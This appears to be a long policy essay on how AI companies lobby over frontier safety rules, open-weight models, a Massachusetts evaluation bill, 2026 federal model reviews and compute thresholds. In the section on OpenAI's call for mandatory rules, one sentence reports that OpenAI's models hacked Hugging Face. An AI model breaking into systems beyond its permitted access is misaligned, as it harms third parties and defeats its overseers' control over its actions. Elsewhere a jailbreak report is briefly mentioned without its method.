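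This sequence suits hosted models better than open ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that Amodei, in an essay published with the framework, wrote that the release of a dangerous model should be "blocked or reversed". Nobody can reverse the release of weights, and the framework does not clearly require the evaluator to finish before the developer publishes them. To cover open models, a legislator would have to add that requirement.

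Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court before imposing a penalty, act only on specified violations and treat equally capable models alike. An export-control order against its top models soon gave the company reason to care about such limits. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) dates the order to 12 June, two days after the framework. Axios reports that Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks without any established procedure.

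Besides CAISI's tests, OpenAI's blueprint calls for yearly audits and for periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified. It would bar federal agencies from using a frontier model without a recognised safety evaluation of the whole system, including its safeguards. This could be awkward for open-weight models, because an agency that ran one on its own servers might need an evaluation of its own setup.

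The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal framework to replace state rules on frontier safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Congress should replace state rules only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. OpenAI's position would give developers one set of rules, but it could also replace strict state laws with weaker federal ones.

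Altman proposed a US-led international forum. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the forum would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as an incentive to comply.

### Two versions of a Massachusetts bill

The companies risked little by supporting these plans because Congress had not acted on any of them. In Massachusetts, they had to choose between actual bills.

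Anthropic endorsed a version of the state bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. On 21 July OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Three days later the state Senate passed a version closer to the one Anthropic endorsed.

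Under the Massachusetts Senate's provision, described in Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026), outside evaluators would review the leading labs' models at least every 120 days for the potential to kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. The state would publish the findings but could not use them to halt development. Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. It had also paid for a poll of 1,264 registered voters, released on 20 July. The poll, MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), found broad support for state safety rules.

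OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois's yearly compliance audit instead of requiring independent model evaluations. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart. OpenAI argued that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers the legislators feared. On 18 and 19 August, it wrote to the legislators negotiating the final bill, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Google objected that no testing standards existed, so companies could not know whether they would comply.

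The price of the reviews is unlikely to be the main issue. At $540,000 each, the figure assumed earlier for an Illinois audit, three a year would cost about $1.6 million. Delaying a release could cost a leading lab far more, but the provision schedules reviews by the calendar, so they might not cause delays.

OpenAI had itself asked Congress for periodic independent assessments. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published nine days before the Senate vote, argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have more resources and access to classified systems. The argument is reasonable, but it also let OpenAI support a strict rule that Congress might never pass while opposing a similar one that a state might pass within weeks.

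The reviews would do less for open-weight models, although the dispute was not about them. An evaluator who found a danger in such a model four months after release could warn people but could not get the weights withdrawn. The provision may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House version does not contain it and that the two chambers must agree by 5 January.

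### The July letter and Anthropic's refusal to sign

Kimi K3 made open weights central to the debate in July. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese developers. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, rival companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

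Microsoft organised the open-weights letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, which was debatable because Meta had opened its API for Muse Spark 1.1 two weeks earlier without publishing the weights. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), and by 2 August there were 235 signatories, not including Anthropic.

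In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the companies oppose premature restrictions and ask the government to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They defend distillation (training one model on another's answers) as a normal technique and want narrow legal remedies for its unlawful use.

The letter contains no objection to safety tests, so OpenAI could sign it without contradicting its June blueprint. The signatories argue against prohibiting open weights and do not discuss a temporary delay. Many of them would probably consider an API-first stage premature, but a company could sign the letter and later accept a short one for a model that failed a test.

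Amodei replied on 27 July, on Anthropic's website. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He admitted that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He proposed three other measures:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
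- action against large-scale distillation
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He also disagreed with the letter about who benefits from wide access. He worried that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences such as vaccines would take years to deploy. He wanted tests of whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. An open model might pass such tests, but he did not say what should happen to one that failed.

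### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

By September OpenAI was asking for more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. The rules would apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, which covered the approval of independent organisations to assess AI risks, the regulation of AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

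Lehane warned that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, and are not at the frontier. An API-first law would be hard to reconcile with this warning, because it would restrict open developers and leave closed ones almost untouched. But he did not explain how Congress should treat an open model that does reach the frontier, which is the case an API-first law would be written for.

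OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills. Lehane said the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. Nair points instead to the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Both explanations could be true, and OpenAI may also have wanted to repair its reputation.

### Why a request reveals little about motive

A company that sincerely fears catastrophic misuse would ask governments to require tests of powerful models, but so might a company that already runs such tests and wants its rivals to have to pay for their own. Such a request is evidence about motive only to the extent that one kind of company is more likely to make it than the other.

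Suppose an observer initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be mainly sincere or mainly self-interested. If 80% of sincere labs and 60% of self-interested ones would ask for compulsory testing, the request raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 57%. If the lab instead supports a costly rule that 30% of sincere labs and 5% of self-interested ones would support, the probability rises to 86%. These invented percentages illustrate why an unusual request can be more informative than a common one.

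Companies have mixed motives, and their staff disagree with each other. Four kinds of evidence can still help, and it's only fair to look for them at companies that defend open weights as well as those that sell closed models.

### Support for rules that cost the supporter more

The most persuasive evidence would be a company backing a rule that hurts it more than its rivals. None of the five companies considered here provides a clear example, though Anthropic comes closest. In April 2026 OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would have limited frontier developers' liability for large-scale harm, and Anthropic supported an opposing bill (Munis, 2026). Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* adds that Anthropic lobbied against SB 3444. The bill would have protected Anthropic too, so opposing it left both companies exposed to the same lawsuits.

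Anthropic's other requests are less revealing because they wouldn't burden the company much. Limits on chip sales would hurt Chinese developers and Nvidia, and a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's own models from imitation. Both might improve national security, as Amodei argues.

OpenAI signed a letter supporting free alternatives to its main products, which went against one of its commercial interests. But it gave up little by signing. It had already released open models of its own, it signed only after people noticed its absence, and the letter did not commit it to oppose any particular bill. The monitoring rule it requested from California in August would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had not yet built a monitoring system.

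Microsoft is partly in the same position as OpenAI. In *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, 吕 (2026) points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder but also rents out the servers on which customers run open models. It can therefore profit from both open and closed models. Its 2023 proposal to license data centres would have cost Microsoft money, but would probably have cost smaller hosts more relative to their revenue.

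Nvidia's and Meta's requests closely match their interests. Nvidia sells chips for open models and plans to spend $26 billion over five years developing its own. It would also benefit from the public spending on computing power that the letter requests. Meta can use free models to undercut rivals' subscription prices. In these documents, neither company has backed a rule that would clearly burden it more than its competitors. They may still be sincere, since a company that believed open models were safer would have signed the same letter.

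### Attitudes to exemptions

In 2023, 2025 and 2026, OpenAI asked for exemptions for small companies, and Anthropic's framework covers only very large developers. An incumbent that wanted to burden startups would oppose such exemptions, so this is good evidence against the simplest accusation, that OpenAI and Anthropic want safety rules in order to crush startups.

It is weaker evidence that they don't want to restrain open-weight competitors, since few startups can train a frontier model and the more serious competition comes from companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Yet Anthropic's framework might miss some of these companies too. Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million is far below the revenue threshold, so the framework would cover Z.ai only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Anthropic therefore probably didn't draft the rule to suppress open-weight rivals.

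Amodei wrote in July that *all* sufficiently capable models should be tested, but his company's June thresholds could exempt a very capable open model from a firm with modest revenue. A company concerned mainly about irreversible release would presumably object to that exemption. Anthropic partly acknowledges the problem by saying that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

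Exemptions that a company would use itself deserve more suspicion. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to California would have excused it from state rules on the basis of commitments it had already made. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia asked policymakers in July to hold off on restricting open weights, which all three profit from, but they did not ask for open models to be exempt from every test. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint gave its partner OpenAI no special treatment, although OpenAI would have been among the first companies to need a licence.

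### Positions that move with the market

Self-interest is a natural explanation when a company's view of regulation changes with its commercial position, and Microsoft's record fits this pattern best. In 2023, when OpenAI's closed models were central to its AI business, Microsoft proposed that highly capable models run only in licensed data centres. In 2026, when customers were using many companies' models on its servers, it organised a letter arguing that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe. Its position moved a long way in the same direction as its business, though the change may also reflect three more years of evidence about open models, and the letter opposed a ban rather than licensing.

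OpenAI's policy changes don't follow its market position as closely. It asked for licensing in 2023, when it was well ahead, and opposed pre-release approval in 2025, when competition was stronger. That change fits self-interest. But in 2026, when competition was stronger still and Kimi K3 was close behind, OpenAI again asked for mandatory rules. Rising capabilities and its own security failures explain this second reversal better than its market share does. OpenAI still opposes giving CAISI a veto, so it has not returned to its 2023 position.

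Anthropic has moved towards supporting stricter rules as it has grown. In 2024 it wanted California to drop pre-harm enforcement, and in 2026 it asked for a government power to block dangerous models. By July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public at valuations approaching $1 trillion, according to 吕, so each had more to gain from keeping rivals out. But the models had also become much more dangerous over the same period, so the timing alone can't show whether size or danger explains the company's change in position.

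Anthropic's conduct towards its own rules is also ambiguous. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to pause development when its safety reviews classified a model as dangerous, citing competition and the lack of federal regulation (TBPN Digest, *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments*, 2026). A sincere company might well conclude that pausing alone achieves nothing and that only a law binding everyone will work, but a self-interested company would give the same explanation.

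Meta published its Llama models freely, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released openly. The first Muse Spark models were closed. Meta still signed the July 2026 letter, and it published weights in October. Its policy position stayed the same while its business came to include both open and closed models, which is slight evidence that the position is sincere. Nvidia sells chips whichever models succeed, and its commercial interest in more open models has not changed enough to test its sincerity in the same way.

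### Private requests and public statements

A company that asks for regulation in public and works against it in private is probably seeking credit for a rule it doesn't want. The best-known accusation of this kind concerns OpenAI. In June 2023 TIME published a paper that the company had sent to EU officials in 2022. The paper argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. When the article appeared, Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. The paper predated his tour and did not oppose all rules for such systems, but it shows that OpenAI was more specific about the duties it wanted to avoid than its public appeals suggested.

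OpenAI took two more sharply contrasting positions in 2026, both publicly. In April it backed the liability protection in SB 3444, and in June it wrote in its blueprint that the law "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility" for severe harms. These positions do not flatly contradict each other, because SB 3444 attached conditions to its protection. OpenAI also warned Washington about open weights and then signed the July letter, but this is not a clear contradiction either, because the letter's signatories concede that open models carry "real and distinct risks". In the Massachusetts dispute, OpenAI's letters to legislators matched what its staff told reporters.

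Anthropic's known lobbying also matches its public statements. It opposed SB 3444 in public and in private, and it published its letters asking for changes to SB 1047. Its sponsorship of the Massachusetts poll was disclosed on the poll itself.

Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have clear public positions on open weights, but there is much less evidence of their lobbying to compare those positions with. American lobbying reports generally list the bills a company discussed and the money it spent, but not what it asked officials to change.

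## How companies influence AI rules, and who gained from the US reviews of 2026

A company's public requests to a government don't show whether it got what it asked for. Proving capture takes evidence that an attempt at influence changed a rule and that the change harmed the public. Researchers who study AI policy have mostly documented only the attempts.

### Which channels experts notice

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts held in January and February 2024. The experts included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people at American, British and European think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

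Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. Industry's influence on academic research came up in ten, and companies' control of information about their own models came up in nine. Donations and gifts were described as important in only four.

Companies can set the agenda openly. Experts noted that legislators may use companies' published safety policies as the starting point for a law. If those policies describe the safeguards of a hosted model, the law may end up requiring every developer to have them. Supporters of open weights also set agendas, for example by telling officials that open source drives economic growth.

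Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and a majority worried more about weak rules than about strict ones that protect incumbents. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One said that developers weren't yet seeking such protection because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, given the valuations that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reached. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. But the former congressional staffer described something close to raising rivals' costs, in which a large company may want the law to copy its existing practices so that it spends little and its competitors have to catch up.

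In the interviews, two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who became involved with Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The final Act relaxed some duties for open-source models, though not for the most capable ones. It is hard to say how much his lobbying contributed, because other supporters of open source wanted similar exemptions.

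The counts come from 17 interviews, some arranged through the researchers' own contacts. They reflect what those experts noticed in early 2024 and don't measure which channel changed the most rules.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for evidence in news articles instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then read 75 Reuters stories published around the three international AI summits held between late 2023 and early 2025, and 25 articles from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 of the 100 articles contained none.

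These totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of articles from the forum but only 3% of articles from Reuters. The researchers on the forum were sharing stories about industry influence, so 40% is probably too high to be typical. The 3% may be too low, because much lobbying happens in private and never reaches a news agency.

The totals also depend on the readers' judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any mechanism they still disagreed on, but another pair might well have produced a different list.

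Some of the mechanisms differ from regulatory capture in the usual sense. The most common category outside public debate covers companies that ignore or stretch existing law on privacy, copyright, labour or competition, which a company can do without shaping any rule in its favour. None of the 27 mechanisms is specifically about requesting strict rules that would burden rivals, though "lobbying" could include such requests.

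Birhane and colleagues found that the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. Both are arguments for weaker rules, which fits the fears of the interviewed experts better than it fits Sacks's accusation against Anthropic. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they also state that their results do not measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect regulation.

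*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but it also expresses doubt that technology companies seek regulatory moats. It says they have rarely lobbied for new ones in recent decades, though they have often exploited existing rules. It also raises concerns about lobbying by groups whose business AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups could well lobby over an API-first stage. A record company, for instance, might want a longer stage because a host can block requests for imitations of its songs, while someone with the weights can remove the block.

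### What companies tell regulators in writing

Public comments are more closely tied to the rules, because they go to the officials responsible for them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They looked for signs of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

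They found little sign of it in the comments. For comments of the same length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to them.

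Tran and colleagues also checked which commenters cited their own work. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 made 55% of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. An official who relied on the comments would therefore depend on a small set of organisations, but industry would not dominate it.

The study covers only what companies were willing to put in writing, however, and a company with good access to officials may not need to cite sources. Many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether any comment changed one. They describe mixed findings from other fields. Some research concludes that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to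 the binding text, and that agencies often cite comments they reject.

All three methods would mislead if one company met officials 50 times and failed to stop an API-first stage, while another persuaded them in a single phone call to add a safeguards test that no open-weight model can pass. A count of contacts would make the first company look 50 times as active, although only the second changed the rule.

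### Lobbyists and election money

Wei and colleagues cite the advocacy group Public Citizen's finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

These figures show that businesses have far more lobbyists than their critics do. They don't separate closed developers from supporters of open weights, and "industry" presumably includes banks and hospitals that only use AI. They also predate every American bill discussed here, from SB 1047 onwards.

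Some election donors also share an interest in lighter regulation despite their different stakes in open-weight models. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy" and work against those it considered hostile to technology. One of the experts interviewed said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues later recorded pledges of tens of millions of dollars for industry-friendly policies from Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

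Birhane and colleagues also mention the $250 million that Elon Musk gave to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. Musk owns xAI, a closed-model developer, as well as rocket and car companies, so it is unclear how much of that money was related to AI. The pledges from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Zuckerberg were for the 2026 midterms, but they don't show how much anyone actually spent, or whether closed developers or open-weight supporters spent more.

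A donation is also weak evidence that the donor influenced a legislator. A legislator who opposes an API-first law may have received the donation because of that opposition. Researchers would need to compare the legislator's position before and after the donation, and even then other events could explain a change.

### Three federal interventions in June

In the federal reviews of 2026, the government influenced who could use particular models and when. These reviews are the nearest American case so far to compulsory staged release. The main difference from an API-first stage is that officials restricted hosted models but not open weights.

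The executive order of 2 June came first and introduced voluntary reviews of up to 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes their purpose as cybersecurity. A leaked earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing also covers preclearance and permits. Just Security points out that to create a permit system, the president would in any case have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

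Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect, and Anthropic's two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, were offline until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the jailbreak report behind the action apparently came from Amazon, and that officials used no formal test or agreed threshold. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and also develops competing models, so it could both lose and gain from the shutdown.

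The next day, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) questioned whether export controls were meant to cover AI models at all. It warned that developers would have to keep guessing which law officials might use next. In July, a second Cato commentary (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It noted that, by Anthropic's account, the company had tested the model with officials beforehand and been assured that it was safe. The government's later case rested on verbal evidence.

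OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model and did so at the White House's request. OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default".

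The GPT-5.6 launch was a staged release in which the government helped choose the first users. No law compelled OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen its main competitor lose its best models. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

The June order also called for a written framework for these voluntary reviews. On 3 August, Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*) reported that the White House had met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The next day, officials previewed it to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mitchell (2026, *SCOOP*).

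Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Within two weeks the government had released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

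Outsiders therefore still lack basic facts. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last answer would matter to a company that also wants Britain's AI Security Institute to test its model before release.

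The criteria that bring a model under the framework matter most for competition. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that training compute should serve only as a first screen, because later training can add dangerous abilities without crossing a compute threshold. It recommends that officials also consider capability tests and how a developer releases the model, including whether it publishes the weights. A developer that doesn't know whether the framework uses any of these criteria can't tell whether to expect a review.

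The government may have security reasons for secrecy. Publishing a list of its cyberattack tests could help a developer train its model to pass them, or show attackers what officials fear. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who must take the test, how long a review lasts and what happens to a model that fails.

### Who gained

| Group | Likely cost | Possible gain |
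|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two models offline for 19 days | An early look at the framework |
| OpenAI | Slower launch of GPT-5.6 | Customers who left Anthropic in June; an early look at the framework |
| Approved users of GPT-5.6 | None obvious | A new model before their competitors had it |
| Open-weight developers | Doubt about future reviews | Exempt from the framework in August |
| Closed developers with few contacts in government | Little idea what reviewers want | None obvious |
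| The administration | Criticism and a lawsuit | More power over developers |

The first two companies on this list are leading incumbents, which counts against simple regulatory capture. An industry that controlled its regulator would hardly have let it take Anthropic's best products off the market. If, as assumed earlier, a model's value falls as fast as the price of equivalent AI work, 19 days use up 12.5% of its remaining lifetime value. If value halves each year, they use up 3.5%. Anthropic's customers could not use the model during the wait, whereas customers of an API-first developer could at least have done so.

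Incumbents also compete with each other, so a rule that hurts one can help another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout the 19 days, so some of Anthropic's customers presumably switched to it, and some may have stayed. But the government restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI was directing the policy.

The organisations that received GPT-5.6 first could also have gained an advantage, though this is easier to overlook. If the White House approved one security company but not its competitor, the first could build the model into its products while the second waited. This advantage would arise regardless of who develops AI, under any staged release in which officials choose the early users, including one that a safety agency ran in good faith.

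Open-weight developers also gained, at least formally. A representative of Reflection AI had reportedly asked officials in June to exempt some open models according to their capability, and the August framework did not cover any open models. This may reflect successful lobbying, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) suggests instead that officials built the framework around voluntary cooperation and could not expect it from Chinese laboratories. Mitchell reports that at the August meeting officials were already considering extending the framework to open models. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether Reflection AI's request had any effect.

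### How secret terms could help firms with access

AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that a licensing system can become a lasting barrier to competitors that protects incumbents. The August meeting suggests how this might happen, even though those incumbents were the first to suffer.

Two hypothetical developers finish equally safe models on the same day. Officials treat both models alike, and neither developer asks for a favour. One has seen the framework, so it prepares the paperwork early, gives officials a nearly finished version 30 days before launch, and launches on time. The other hears about the review only when its model is ready. It needs 20 days to prepare and then waits 30 days for the review, so it launches 50 days late. On the faster of the two assumptions about how models lose value, it loses about 30% of the model's lifetime value.

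Negotiation could widen the gap between established companies and newcomers. A company that talks to officials every week can explain an odd test result or suggest a narrower restriction, while a newcomer may not know whom to call. Anthropic's testing with officials did not prevent the June order, but the company had people in Washington who could spend the following weeks negotiating the models' return.

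The government may have gained the most. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a well-intentioned choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. An official who can delay a release could demand concessions unrelated to safety. Transformer says it is hard to tell whether the June action was motivated by safety concerns or hostility, given the government's poor relationship with Anthropic. If it was hostility, the public was harmed by political abuse of the power rather than by industry capture, and a board designed only to keep lobbyists out would not have prevented it.

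### Records that would decide it

Most of the evidence needed to choose between these explanations probably exists in government and company files:

- **Drafts of the framework, with dates.** Researchers could compare each change with what companies had asked for just before it. The history of the open-weight exemption would be especially useful.
- **Emails and meeting notes.** These should include Amazon's jailbreak report and any contact between officials and Anthropic's competitors before 12 June.
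- **A log of every review.** It would give the date each developer submitted a model, the test results, the date of the decision and any conditions.
- **The list of organisations approved for GPT-5.6.** It would need to include those that asked and were refused, with the reasons.
- **Weekly sales or usage figures for competing models.** These would show where Anthropic's customers went in June and how many returned in July.

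The review log would be the best place to start because it records what happened to each company, not what anyone intended. If one model waited 10 days and another with similar test results waited 30, officials would have to explain the difference. They might have a good reason, such as the better-known developer's record of reliable testing. Carpenter describes this innocent kind of advantage in drug approval. The emails could then show whether officials gave that reason when they made the decision or came up with it afterwards.

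## Rules that could keep a mandate from favouring incumbents

How much an API-first stage would help large firms depends partly on how legislators write the law. They can exempt small developers, let developers meet the API requirement with rented servers, limit the regulator's discretion, or ask incumbents for something in return for their advantage. Most of these protections either reduce safety or disadvantage some other group of developers.

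### Who has to comply

Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Smaller developers would be exempt mainly because of the financial condition, since 10^25 FLOP costs only about $19 million at October's rental prices.

Three hypothetical developers show how much the choice of threshold matters. A closed lab trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $5 billion a year and spends $3 billion on research. An open-weight firm uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $100 million and spends $300 million on research. A non-profit uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, run on public supercomputers in donated time, and has $5 million in cash.

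| Threshold | Closed lab | Open-weight firm | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP alone | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 10^26 FLOP alone | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's two conditions | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Dangerous capability | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Anthropic's conditions exempt both open developers, which would spare them the fixed costs of compliance. But if an API-first law used the same conditions, both could publish weights without going through the API stage, however dangerous their models were. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone has the opposite problem, because it treats the non-profit the same as the closed lab.

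### The cliff at the threshold

The regulatory cliff described earlier is small if only paperwork is counted, because the assumed compliance cost of $2 million a year is 0.4% of $500 million. An API-first stage could cost much more. The earlier estimates put the loss from a 60-day wait at 5% to 17% of a model's total value, so an open-weight company that earns $499 million has a good reason to stay below $500 million.

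A company close to the revenue threshold could stay below it by delaying a contract or moving its research into a separate firm. It could also sell itself to a company that the law already covers, which would make the industry more concentrated. Counting affiliated companies together and averaging revenue over three years would make the threshold harder to avoid, but neither would discourage a sale.

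Legislators could also give a growing company a year before its first audit, so that its obligations don't all begin the moment it crosses the threshold. A grace period makes less sense for the staged release requirement, because nobody can recall weights that a company publishes during that period.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers each year as chips get cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed two common thresholds. They project the growth in total AI computing and assume that developers will keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

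| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 103 to 306 | 165 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 | 81 |

The forecasts count models worldwide, so they overstate how many any one country's law would cover. But the underlying data leave out less notable models.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. A law covering only models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year, with little growth through 2028. A small developer would not come under the law merely because computing had become cheaper.

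However, a threshold that rises with the largest training run can exempt models that are still dangerous. Suppose 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model that can attack a power grid. When the largest run reaches 10^28 FLOP, the threshold will have risen to 10^27, and the model will be exempt even though it can still attack the grid.

A training-compute threshold can also miss capable models. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe several ways to get more capability from the same training compute, such as distilling a larger model into a smaller one or letting a model work for longer on each answer. They suggest that regulators adjust for these methods, allowing for up to about a tenfold reduction in training compute for models built by distillation and similar techniques.

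That adjustment would close a loophole, but it could hurt small developers. If a startup spent about $3 million on 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to distil a larger model, the regulator might count its work as 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the startup's model over the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes avoiding these problems by regulating large companies instead of particular models. Its sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier AI.

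They give several reasons to distrust compute thresholds. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Lawyers would also have to settle what counts as training compute, for example whether it includes failed runs that the developer restarted or the generation of artificial training data. Companies could exploit the uncertainty to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would have to audit them to find out. A company's spending is easier for legislators to track and changes more slowly than AI technology does.

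More broadly, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker, because it keeps changing its systems and has to keep defending them. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They approve drugs product by product because a drug does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

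This fits hosted models well, but published weights are more like the drug, because the developer loses control of them on release. A law that covers only big spenders would therefore be better suited to audits, security rules and whistleblower protection than to an API-first stage.

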